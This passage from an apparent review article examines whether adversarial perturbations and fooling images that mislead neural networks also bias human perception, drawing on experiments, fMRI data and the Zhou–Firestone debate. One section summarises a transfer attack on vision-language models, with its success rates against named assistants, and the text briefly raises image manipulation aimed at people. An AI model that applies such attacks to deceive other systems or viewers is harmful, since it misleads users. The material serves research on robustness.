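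At the larger budgets, people could still be reasoning about what they see. With a budget of 16, a participant might notice woolly patches in one copy and decide it must be the "sheep". Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people in earlier studies could have made this kind of educated guess. Such a guess is much less plausible at a budget of 2, where the copies look almost identical. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

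The researchers also checked whether a few unusual pictures produced the result in Experiment 4 and found no sign that they had. More noticeable perturbations, such as a texture across a plain sky, didn't influence people more than less noticeable ones. The pictures that influenced people most also tended to most affect a network not used in the attack, but the rank correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. The perturbations shifted people's and networks' responses in the same direction on average, but a network's response was a poor predictor of which pictures would affect people most.

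### How small is the human bias?

In Experiment 4, at a perturbation budget of 2, people made the choice the attack targeted on 52% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, so this is one extra targeted choice in every 50 trials. A network that was not used to create the attack made the targeted choice on 85.3% of trials.

The two percentages are easier to compare after converting them to sensitivity, or d′, a standard measure in the study of perception. Suppose that each copy gives the observer an impression of how cat-like it is, and that these impressions vary around an average according to a bell curve. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for the two copies, measured in standard deviations. If the observer always picks the copy with the stronger impression, and p is the share of choices that match the attack, then

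d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 accounts for the comparison of two variable impressions, whose difference varies more than either one alone. For people, Φ⁻¹(0.52) is about 0.05, which gives a sensitivity of 0.07. For the network, Φ⁻¹(0.853) is about 1.05, which gives 1.5. By this measure, the network was about 20 times as sensitive as people.

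The conversion is rough. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so its figure reflects differences between pictures rather than variation in its responses to one picture. The human figure also averages over people and pictures that may differ considerably.

Inattention can't explain much of the gap. If participants had ignored the pictures and guessed on half the trials, an overall score of 52% would mean 54% on the trials where they did look. That would raise their sensitivity only to 0.14.

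Detecting an effect this small takes a lot of data. With 96 test trials split evenly across four budgets, each participant judged about 24 pairs at a budget of 2. A participant who guessed would match the attack 12 times on average, and one with a 52% rate would match it 12.5 times, so no single session could show whether a particular person was biased. Across nearly 400 people, the same bias would produce almost 200 more matches than guessing.

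Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four reasons why networks are much more vulnerable than people. People learn from richer experience than still pictures, and they use vision for many tasks besides naming things. Standard networks also don't explicitly represent three-dimensional scenes, and they lack the feedback connections found throughout the visual cortex. The paper cites studies in which adding similar features made networks more robust, but its own experiments don't test which differences protect people.

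The role of feedback is particularly uncertain. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with unlimited time might resist perturbations because feedback has time to act. The later experiments found a bias even with unlimited time, so feedback doesn't remove their influence completely. It could still help keep a weak influence from changing what people say they see. Klein and colleagues found that hurrying people did not make their answers more like those of networks, which also suggests that feedback is at most part of the explanation.

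Both papers raise the possibility that someone could alter a photograph of a politician to make the person seem more or less trustworthy, but neither tested such judgments. The experiments also made an influence easy to detect by showing two copies side by side and naming the class to look for. Someone reading the news sees only one copy and isn't told what to look for. A tiny bias could still matter if it affected millions of viewers, but a separate experiment would be needed to find out whether one exists for a trait such as trustworthiness.

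### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that a perturbation of about two and a half levels can't make a person mistake bananas for a crocodile. They argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, which such a small change can't significantly alter. The claim they doubt is much stronger than the one these experiments support.

They also describe a test that could prove them wrong, in which observers would see the perturbed picture in central vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and then choose between "banana" and "crocodile". They don't say how often people would have to answer "crocodile" for the result to be convincing.

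Some well-known cases of mistaken perception don't count against the conjecture. Visual illusions depend on particular arrangements of shapes, and ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit drawing are rare, whereas an attack on a standard network works on almost any photograph. Elsayed and colleagues illustrated their paper with a perturbed picture of a cat that seems to be a dog even when people look for a long time, but the original cat already resembled a dog. They note that they didn't use this picture in the experiment and that typical pictures didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

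The 2023 experiments addressed part of the criticism of the earlier study by giving participants as long as they wanted and including unrelated pairs of target classes, such as elephant and clock, or sheep and chair. But the results are compatible with the crocodile conjecture. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed pictures, the participants made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16, more than six times the size in the conjecture.

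A perturbation could bias people's perception and still cause almost no wrong answers. If a person mistakes a clean picture of bananas for a crocodile on 1% of brief trials, a perturbation that shifts their impression toward crocodile by 0.07 standard deviations (the human figure from the paired task) would raise the error rate to about 1.2%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 40,000 trials with perturbed pictures and as many with clean ones. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the network's figure, would raise the rate to about 20%.

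These numbers only illustrate the scale, since nobody has measured the impressions directly and the impressions may not carry over from one task to the other. But the numbers show why the paired comparison is a better test for shared confusions. People asked to name the object could make no errors toward the target even if they had a bias as large as the one Veerabadran and colleagues found.

### Perturbations from convolutional and self-attention networks

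If people and networks respond to some of the same patterns, perturbations from some networks should influence people more than those from others. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which are loosely modelled on the visual cortex, with self-attention networks (vision transformers). They trained an ensemble of each kind on the same data, and both ensembles reached about 86% accuracy on ImageNet.

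The researchers first repeated the design of Experiment 4 with each ensemble. People agreed with the convolutional attacks on 51.5% of trials and with the self-attention attacks on 52.5%. Both rates were reliably above chance, which adds some support for the main finding with new sets of networks. The difference between them was not statistically significant.

In Experiment 5, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each perturbed toward the same class by a different ensemble at a budget of 16, and chose which looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance, by far the largest bias in the study.

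The self-attention ensemble relied on shape slightly more than the convolutional one (46.9% against 41.7% on cue conflict images). Its perturbations also contained more edges, often along edges already in the photograph. People were more likely to prefer the copy with more edges when the difference in edges between the two copies was greater, although the correlation was only 0.16. This fits the idea that people respond more to perturbations that affect shape.

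However, Experiment 5 lacks the control that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both copies have the same target, so participants who liked clearer lines would choose the self-attention copy whatever the question. The researchers checked that the two sets of pictures did not differ in overall brightness or contrast, but that doesn't rule out a preference for visible structure. In the version of the experiment where such a preference would cancel out, the advantage was one percentage point and may have been due to chance.

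The comparison is still useful because perturbations from both ensembles influenced people. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that this influence can't depend mainly on how closely a network resembles the anatomy of the visual cortex, since self-attention networks resemble it less. They attribute it to complex statistical patterns in photographs that both people and networks have learned. If so, people and networks share these confusions, although the experiments don't identify the patterns. Perturbations computed on robust networks can influence people much more strongly.

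### Brain responses without a change in judgment

A perturbation could also affect the brain without affecting what people report. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The participants saw 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Each picture appeared in one clean version, two versions perturbed toward "gibbon" by different attacks, and one version with random noise.

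Participants pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Their average accuracy was 97.5% for clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise. Neither accuracy nor response time differed significantly between these conditions.

This task could reveal changed answers but, unlike the paired comparisons, could hardly have detected a weak bias toward the target. The target, a gibbon, is an animal, so a human or animal face that looked slightly more like one would still be animate. The perturbation could cause an error only by making people mistake an object, such as a lamp, for a living thing.

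To compare the brain with the attacked network, Han and colleagues calculated how differently each responded to every pair of pictures. Their patterns would match if, for example, both responded similarly to two faces but very differently to a face and a piece of fruit. The brain's pattern for perturbed pictures matched the network's pattern for clean pictures to a small but significant degree, in all six visual regions they examined with one attack and in three with the other. The brain's patterns for clean and randomly noisy pictures showed no significant match in any region.

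Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas register the perturbation and that some later process corrects for it. The data support this only weakly. Oddly, only the perturbed pictures produced a match between the brain's and the network's responses, although one would expect the best match when both were responding to the same clean pictures. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the noisy fMRI signal made it hard to distinguish the brain's responses to different kinds of noise.

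If perturbations and random noise really do produce different brain activity, that removes one objection to the behavioural results. As Veerabadran and colleagues point out, people couldn't lean toward a target class if their visual system treated a perturbation exactly like random noise. But a difference in brain activity doesn't show which class, if any, the perturbation biases people toward.

### Noticing a perturbation and leaning toward its target

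Researchers who develop attacks often test whether people can see the perturbation, but that doesn't measure whether it biases them.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in writing. The attack perturbs a photograph until several image-recognition networks represent it much like a chosen target picture. At a budget of 16, the perturbations led GPT-6 Astra to describe the target in 60% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97%, although the attack had used neither model.

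They also showed people 25 perturbed and 25 clean pictures and asked them to label each one. The last column below, calculated from their results, is Φ⁻¹ of the share of perturbed pictures labelled "perturbed" minus Φ⁻¹ of the share of clean pictures given that label.

| Budget | Perturbed pictures labelled "perturbed" | Clean pictures labelled "perturbed" | Sensitivity to the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
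| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |

At the larger budget, people labelled perturbed pictures "perturbed" 21 times as often as clean ones, though Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the perturbed pictures passed as clean. People who couldn't see the perturbations at all would have applied the label equally often to both. The participants could see many of the perturbations but were reluctant to call a picture altered unless they were fairly sure.

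The result also depends on the test. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports a survey in which 330 people identified over 80% of the bird photographs perturbed at a budget of 8. The survey used different attacks, and participants had seen an example of a strong perturbation beforehand. They could also compare versions, because each photograph appeared in one clean and four perturbed versions. The high share of perturbed pictures may have made them readier to call a picture perturbed.

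At the same budget, some attacks are much more visible than others. In a second test by Zhao and colleagues, ten people looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks at a budget of 16. All 40 were perturbed, but the participants believed that exactly half were and had to select the 20 most suspicious. They selected 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of the two least visible ones. These figures only show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, because everyone had to select half the pictures and the average would have been 50% however visible the perturbations were.

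*SCOOTER* (2025), a method for testing how noticeable altered pictures are, asks participants to rate how likely it is that someone modified a picture, instead of answering yes or no. The rating can record a faint suspicion that a cautious participant would otherwise report as "clean". It still measures whether people notice the alteration, not which class the altered picture makes them think of.

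Zhao and colleagues didn't ask people whether the perturbed pictures reminded them of the target, so their results can't show whether those who labelled a picture "clean" were unaffected by it. The paired comparisons suggest that such people could still be biased, since participants leaned toward the target even at a budget of 2, where they typically felt they were guessing.

Noticing an alteration doesn't always prevent the error either, at least in a model. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while working out an answer, sometimes described a perturbed area as glitchy but still gave the answer the attack targeted. The attack succeeded on 98% of pictures.

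## Whether people can guess the label a network gives to a fooling image

Unlike a perturbed photograph, a fooling image contains no object that people recognise, yet a network confidently labels it. People might respond to even a weak resemblance to the network's label, because no real object dominates their answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that most people can guess the label more often than chance. Their critics accept the data but dispute how strongly people agree with the network and whether that agreement reveals anything about human vision.

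### Evolving an image toward a label

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, created fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the algorithm stored the image that AlexNet had so far scored highest for that class. At each step, it copied a stored image, changed the copy at random and had AlexNet score it. If the copy scored higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaced that image. The search used only the network's scores, with no human judgment of the images.

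The researchers built images in two ways. In the direct method, each pixel's colour values start as random noise and change independently, and the results look like television static. In the indirect method, a small network calculates each pixel's colour from its position, so one change to the network can affect the whole picture. This method tends to produce regular patterns, such as grids and symmetrical shapes. For example, if the colour follows a sine wave from top to bottom, the picture has repeating stripes.

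AlexNet was much easier to fool with patterns than with noise. Its median confidence was 88.11% for the patterned images after 5,000 generations, but 21.59% for the noise-like images after 20,000. For 45 classes, though, the search found noise-like images that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. A simpler network for handwritten digits reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations with either kind of image.

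Nguyen and colleagues described some of these images as totally unrecognisable to people but didn't test that claim on human observers. They also noticed that many patterned images contained features of the labelled class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Some images became recognisable once a viewer knew the label. The researchers explain that the search only has to find features that distinguish one class from the others, not assemble them into an object. Many features were repeated within an image, and deleting the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly.

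Some of these confusions were specific to one model. Two copies of AlexNet, trained from different random starting points, gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterned images evolved on either one. AlexNet gave GoogLeNet's label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave AlexNet's label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Even these lower figures are far above chance with 1,000 classes, so the two designs also shared some confusions.

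### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answers. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people and five sets of images. In the simplest experiment, people saw one of 48 patterned images by Nguyen and colleagues and chose between the network's label for it and one chosen at random from the other 47. Participants picked the network's label 74% of the time.

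People might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. Another experiment therefore paired the network's first choice with its second, such as "bagel" with "pretzel". A harder version showed all 48 labels at once. In a variant of the 48-label version, the researchers dropped the instruction to think like a machine and asked, "What is this?"

The remaining experiments used other kinds of images:

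- eight noise-like images, from which people chose the best match for a label and five photographs of that class
- 100 perturbed handwritten digits, for which people had to guess the wrong digit that the network had reported
- 22 photographs with a small perturbed patch in one corner
- 106 rendered three-dimensional objects whose surface texture fooled a network from several angles

In each of the eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants matched the network more often than chance, and in five the figure was close to 90%. However, a participant who barely beat chance counts as much toward these percentages as one who matched the network every time.

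### How often people chose the network's label

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers first challenged this result in a short conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019). A year later, they published a fuller reanalysis and five new experiments in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* For each of the original experiments, they calculated how often the average participant chose the network's label.

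| Original experiment | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, random foil | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images, network's second choice as foil | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Noise-like images, eight options | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
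| Perturbed digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a perturbed patch, random foil | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects, random foil | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the experiments with 48 labels. Someone who guesses on all 48 trials will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. The probability that a guesser gets k matches is

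P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of 37.2% to 26.4% gives 45%, so blindfolded participants would score about 45% on the original measure.

A very small effect can produce a very high score, which is a bigger problem than the 45% baseline. If every participant had only a 5% chance of matching the network on each trial, about 81% of them would count as agreeing with it. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half the trials. The baseline matters less because guessers would score 50% in the experiments with two options, and the reported 88% is further above 45% than above 50%.

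Firestone reviewed the critique for the journal eLife, which published the exchange alongside *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* Firestone compares the two measures to calculating the average weight people lost on a diet and counting how many people lost any. If 95% lost some weight, nobody could call the diet totally ineffective, even if the losses were small. Firestone argues that the original measure was therefore suitable for testing whether the images were totally unrecognisable. The review quotes an email in which Nguyen agreed that this phrase might have been an overstatement.

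Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen's team had only said it was possible to make unrecognisable images, and that Zhou and Firestone had gone further by calling the agreement "surprisingly universal". Average agreement was above chance in all eight experiments, which supports Firestone's narrower claim. But the share of participants who beat chance can't show how strongly people agreed with the network.

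A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, applied a stricter test, counting only participants whose individual scores were statistically distinguishable from guessing. By that standard, 81.2% agreed with the network in the simplest experiment, 47.4% in the one with 48 labels, and 8.4% in the one with noise-like images. The last figure is weaker evidence against agreement than it seems, because each person had only eight trials with those images. Someone whose true rate of matching the network was 29% would usually fail the test.

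The post also reports that participants answered "8" for a large share of the perturbed digits, whatever label the network had given them. A plausible reason is that the attack added ink, which makes a digit look more like an 8. The digit experiment is therefore weak evidence that people could tell which mistake the network had made.

### Ruling out labels with a coarse cue

People could score above chance without recognising anything in the picture if the alternative labels were easy to rule out. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterned images and chose three alternative labels for each, naming objects that shared an obvious feature with the image. One image contained a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". Participants chose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could plausibly have such a curve. They agreed with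 the network 28.5% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. A separate group, who saw the same images with randomly chosen alternative labels, agreed 49.8% of the time.

A simple calculation shows how well people could score with the help of a coarse cue. Suppose they recognise three of the 48 patterned images outright. For each of the others, a cue such as colour rules out half of any random foils but none of the carefully chosen ones, and people guess among the remaining labels. The table compares the predicted scores with the actual results. For the four-label tasks, the calculation omits the recognised images, because Dujmović and colleagues screened out pictures that plainly showed the named object.

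| Task | Calculated agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, random foil | 77% | 74% |
| 48 labels | 10% | 10% |
| Four labels, random foils | 47% | 50% |
| Four labels, foils that share the cue | 25% | 28.5% |

The assumptions are only illustrative, and others would fit too, but they show that people can reach 74% agreement with two options without identifying most of the objects named by the network's labels. People and the network could both use a cue that rules out half the labels, so they may still have something in common.

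The original comparison between "bagel" and "pretzel" was also meant to rule out coarse cues, and Zhou and Firestone concluded from it that people could appreciate deeper features in the images. But the network was typically more than 99% confident in its first choice, which left less than 1% for the other 999 labels combined, so its second choice might not be the alternative that people find most tempting.

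Firestone objects that the critics' choice of foils was almost "double-dipping". The critics chose foils that looked right to them, then found that other people agreed. They acknowledge the danger and don't claim to know what agreement would be with all 1,000 labels. Their main evidence is the drop from 49.8% to 28.5%, which shows that people couldn't single out the network's class from others that shared the same coarse features. The network also had all these foils among its options, yet it gave its label with more than 99% confidence.

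Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. In the original experiment with 48 labels, it was above chance for 27 of the 48 images and at or below chance for the other 21. The image the network labeled "chainlink fence" looked like one, but for three-quarters of the images, people's most common answer differed from the network's label. Firestone points out that when people had only two options, agreement was significantly above chance for more than 85% of the images.

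Dujmović and colleagues asked whether people and the network share an idea of at least some classes, such as penguins. They took five fooling images for each of ten classes and had 100 people choose the ones that looked most and least like the class. New participants then labelled the chosen images by picking between the network's label and random alternatives. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the "most like" images but below chance for the "least like" ones, although the network was equally confident about both. In their reply to Firestone, the researchers report that agreement for "tile roof" fell from 75% to about 17% when they used a different image.

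Firestone responds that anyone who selects the least recognisable images will find low agreement, and that Zhou and Firestone had expected attacks to produce a mixture of recognisable and unrecognisable images. This is a fair objection to using the result to estimate typical agreement. But the experiment still shows that high agreement on one fooling image doesn't mean that people and the network recognise the class in the same way.

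### Digits, noise and images that fool ten networks

People did worst on images evolved to fool digit classifiers. Choosing from ten labels, with chance at 10%, they agreed with the network on 13.5% of the patterned digit images and 10.4% of the noise ones, compared with about 26% of the images evolved on ImageNet networks. Dujmović and colleagues attribute the small excess over chance for the patterned digit images to a tendency to answer 0 or 1.

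They also made new noise-like images with a gradient attack, which changed random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave the target label with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three such images beside photographs of the target class and tried to pick the one that contained an object of that class. Their choices were at chance, and no image did significantly better.

Firestone accepts that people were at chance in this experiment but suggests that limited visual acuity may be the cause. A network receives exact pixel values, while people see the image through a screen and eyes that lose fine detail. Participants in the original study did better than chance with evolved noise, but those images often had a small object-like blob near the centre. The method that generates the noise therefore seems to matter.

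The limits of human visual acuity can't explain all the disagreement between people and networks. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, the same evolutionary algorithm produced some patterned images that people could match to a label and others that they couldn't. Some attacks also fool networks with plainly visible changes to an object's colour or pose. In the tests on subtly perturbed photographs, even very small changes weakly biased people's responses.

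In the experiment with gradient-made noise, the team didn't report whether the images that fooled AlexNet also fooled ResNet-18, or the reverse, so these confusions could be specific to each model. If two networks also disagree about the images, people's disagreement with a network doesn't show that human vision is distinctive.

In their last experiment, the researchers therefore selected 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People again chose among four labels. They agreed with the networks more often than chance when the foils were random, but less often than chance when the foils were competing labels. The paper reports that two networks agreed on these images more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own statistical test, which implies agreement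 only a few percentage points below the 25% expected from guessing. By either figure, people did not favour the networks' label over the competing ones.

These images are the study's best candidates for confusions that networks share with one another but not with people. The design favoured disagreement, though, because the team based the competing labels on what 20 other people had called the images, and the first author had removed images that plainly showed the labelled object. When the competing labels were random, people chose the networks' label more often than chance, which suggests that they noticed something related to it but found other labels more convincing. They also agreed with one another more than with the networks.

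### Predicting an answer and seeing what the network sees

Someone can predict a machine's mistake without sharing it. In the digit experiment, for example, a participant might clearly see a 4, notice some stray marks and work out that a machine could label it a 9. A correct prediction shows that the participant can find what misled the network, but not that they see a 9 themselves.

The experiment in which people were asked "What is this?" partly answers this objection. Mean agreement was 10.0%, almost the same as the 10.1% when people were told to think like a machine, so the instruction made little difference. But in both cases people could see the list of labels, so they could search the picture for anything that fitted one of them. That is different from looking at the picture and seeing a bagel without being prompted.

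Zhou and Firestone agree that their participants probably didn't spontaneously recognise most of the images, but argue that the network may not have recognised them either. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A standard classifier can't express that difference because it has to choose one of its labels, as the participants did.

This argument also weakens comparisons of confidence. In their 2019 paper, Dujmović and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their answers, and the ratings were far below the network's 99.6%. The network's figure is a softmax probability and doesn't measure whether the network has a human-like sense of certainty, so we can learn little from the gap about how people and the network see the image.

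In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues more broadly that people and machines should be compared under similar constraints, so that differences in performance are more likely to reflect differences in competence. In linguistics and psychology, competence is what someone knows, and performance is how well they do on a particular task. A person may have the relevant knowledge but still fail a task for superficial reasons.

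A possible example from the critics' experiments is the label "lesser panda", a name for the red panda that many people may not know. Firestone predicts that participants would have chosen "red panda" more often, partly because the image had a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues answer that agreement was also at or below chance for familiar labels such as "cheetah" and "golden retriever". They add that choosing "red panda" because of a red patch would support their claim that people rely on coarse cues.

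The incidental demands of a task can also mask the abilities of AI models, as shown in work by Hu and Frank that *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites. Similar performance doesn't prove that two systems work in the same way, either. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress the difference between a mechanism that is sufficient for a task and one that is necessary. People and a network could therefore choose the same label for different reasons.

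The distinction between performance and competence is not enough to determine which failures conceal real knowledge. To show that people perceive more than a task revealed, researchers need a more sensitive test on which those people succeed.

### More sensitive tests with garbled speech

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, ran such tests with sound. They used an attack that strips a spoken command of acoustic features that a speech-recognition system doesn't need. The system still recognizes the command, but to people it sounds like noise. In an earlier test by the attack's designers, no listener could transcribe these clips.

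Lepori and Firestone replaced transcription with easier choices. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and excluded those who failed checks of their attention or audio quality. In every experiment, guessing would give 50% correct answers.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
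| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the missing word, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% |
| Solve a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

Playing a clip backwards preserves its length, loudness and pitch range, so people couldn't tell the two versions apart by those properties alone. Once people know that the missing word is either "milk" or "medicine", they may listen again for the phrase that fits. Hiding the options addresses this problem, which also affects fooling images. When the options were hidden, participants who played a clip only once heard all of it before they saw the choices, and they were still right 69.8% of the time.

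The sums are weaker evidence than Lepori and Firestone suggest. They argue that a listener has to understand essentially every word, because mishearing one would make the problem difficult or impossible. But all the answers were between 0 and 9, and the wrong option was random. Someone who caught only "seven plus" would know that the answer was at least seven and could often rule out the other option. A partial cue can therefore raise accuracy here, as colour can with fooling images.

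The study does establish that people can perceive some of what a machine detects in a signal they can't put into words, so people who can't name a fooling image may still see something in it. However, each clip began as real speech, and the correct answer was what the original voice had said, so listeners who succeeded had recovered part of a real message. A patterned image labelled "bagel" never contained a bagel, so guessing that label can show only that people notice some of the same resemblance as the network.

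## Using robust networks to change what people see

Perturbations computed on robust networks can make most people name a different object, while the subtle perturbations computed on standard networks usually shift people's choices by only a few percentage points. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to steer photographs toward a chosen class, and people picked that class about 60% of the time. It is unclear whether those people were mistaken, because the perturbation may have added a new object to the picture.

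### Why adversarial training changes the perturbations

An attack changes whatever the network relies on. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so an attack with a straight-line (L2) budget changes each pattern in proportion to its weight. The classifier for cats and trucks described earlier gave a coarse pattern a weight of 1 and a fine pattern a weight of 20. The squares of the changes add up to the square of the budget, so the fine pattern takes up 400/401 of the squared budget. A person who can't see the fine pattern therefore sees almost nothing in the change that looks like a truck or a cat.

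Adversarial training removes this option. Suppose the attacker may shift each pattern by 0.1 during training. A pattern's average under attack is then its usual average minus 0.1, and its best weight is that reduced average divided by its variance, or zero if the reduced average is negative. The coarse pattern, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1, gets a weight of 0.9. The fine pattern's average falls from 0.05 to -0.05, so its weight is zero. An attack can now change the label only by changing the coarse pattern, which people can see too. Changing the label of a typical truck takes an L2 distance of 1, compared with 0.1 before adversarial training.

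Tsipras and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the gradient of a standard deep network, displayed as a picture, looks like random speckle, while the gradient of a robust network follows edges and other recognisable parts of the object. Large perturbations computed on a robust network often make an image look like the wrong class. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires the patterns a network relies on to survive small changes, and people may not use all of those patterns. Robust networks still disagree with people about many images.

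### Disrupting one category and steering toward another

Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet-50: a standard one and three trained against perturbations with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. These budgets are distances measured across the whole image, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The researchers took photographs from nine animal classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and perturbed each photograph with PGD, using one untargeted attack and eight targeted attacks, one for each of the other classes.

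The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no mask after it, and participants had unlimited time to press one of nine labelled buttons, whose positions changed on every trial. Blue circles and triangles appeared among the animals. Anyone who got these wrong was probably pressing at random, so the researchers adjusted each person's results to account for this.

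With a perturbation budget of 30, untargeted attacks on the robust network trained with a budget of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Attacks of the same size on the standard network had only a very weak effect.

The 90% figure is less informative than it looks, because someone guessing among nine buttons would miss the original class 89% of the time. An attack that merely made the animals unrecognisable would give almost the same result. The targeted attacks are stronger evidence. People chose the class the researchers had picked on about 60% of trials, compared with the 11% expected from guessing, and poor visibility can't explain a shift toward that particular class. Targeted attacks on the standard network had no such effect.

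People were still more stable than the network. Attacks on people rely on transfer, so the fair comparison was with a second robust network that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed this second network's.

More adversarial training did not always increase a network's effect on people. The network trained at a budget of 1 influenced people less than the one trained at 3, and the one trained at 10 disrupted their answers less than the one trained at 3 at any given perturbation size. Springer and colleagues had found a similar optimum for attacks that transfer between networks, though at a much lower level of robustness.

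The effect also occurred when the starting images were not familiar photographs. All the rates below are for targeted attacks with a budget of 30.

| Starting image | People chose the target |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the same collection as the training images | 60% |
| Pictures of the same animals from other sources | 51% |
| Miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

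Steering also worked toward animal classes the network had never been trained to name, though less strongly. The researchers defined each of these classes by the network's average internal response to 60 example pictures. In another test, they steered images toward two classes at once, such as frog and bird, and often produced an image in which people could recognise both.

Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one perceived category to another "wormholes". In their view, a 60% success rate suggests that several categories, but perhaps not all, lie close to a typical photograph. They tested one network design and don't know which routes work for everyone and which depend on the person.

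### How large the budget was

A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, but large compared with most attacks on networks. The table lists the L2 distances of several changes to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Where a study limited the change to each pixel, the table gives the largest L2 distance possible under that limit.

| Change | L2 distance |
|---|---|
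| Turning one black pixel white | 1.7 |
| Training budget of the most effective robust network | 3 |
| Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture (0.01 per pixel) | 3.9 |
| Training budget of 4 levels, common for robust ImageNet networks | 6.1 |
| Largest budget in the paired comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues (16 levels) | 24 |
| Main budget in the human tests by Gaziv and colleagues | 30 |
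| Budget in the main 2018 test by Elsayed and colleagues (32 levels) | 49 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 |
| Greatest possible distance | 388 |

A distance of 30, spread evenly across an image, changes every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255. That is nearly eight times the size in the crocodile conjecture, so the result doesn't refute it. The attack by Elsayed and colleagues could change an image more than this one could, and people saw the result for only 63 milliseconds, yet it raised their error rate by less than ten percentage points. The origin of a perturbation can evidently matter more than its size.

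Gaziv and colleagues limited perturbations to a size of 30 because random perturbations up to that size hardly affect human recognition. But random noise is the weakest test of such a limit, as Ford and colleagues' work on errors in noise showed for networks. A perturbation size that is harmless in almost every direction can still be large enough to depict something in the image if the direction is chosen carefully.

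### Has the picture become a picture of something else?

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, object to earlier human studies on the grounds that a large enough perturbation budget would let an attacker paint a cat over a dog. People who then answered "cat" would be correct, even though the image was still labeled "dog". Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that an L2 budget above about 20 is enough to paste in a target object without using a network.

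With a budget of 30, an attacker who concentrates the change on a 56-by-56-pixel patch, one sixteenth of the image, can alter every colour value there by about 79 levels, which is enough to draw a small, visible animal.

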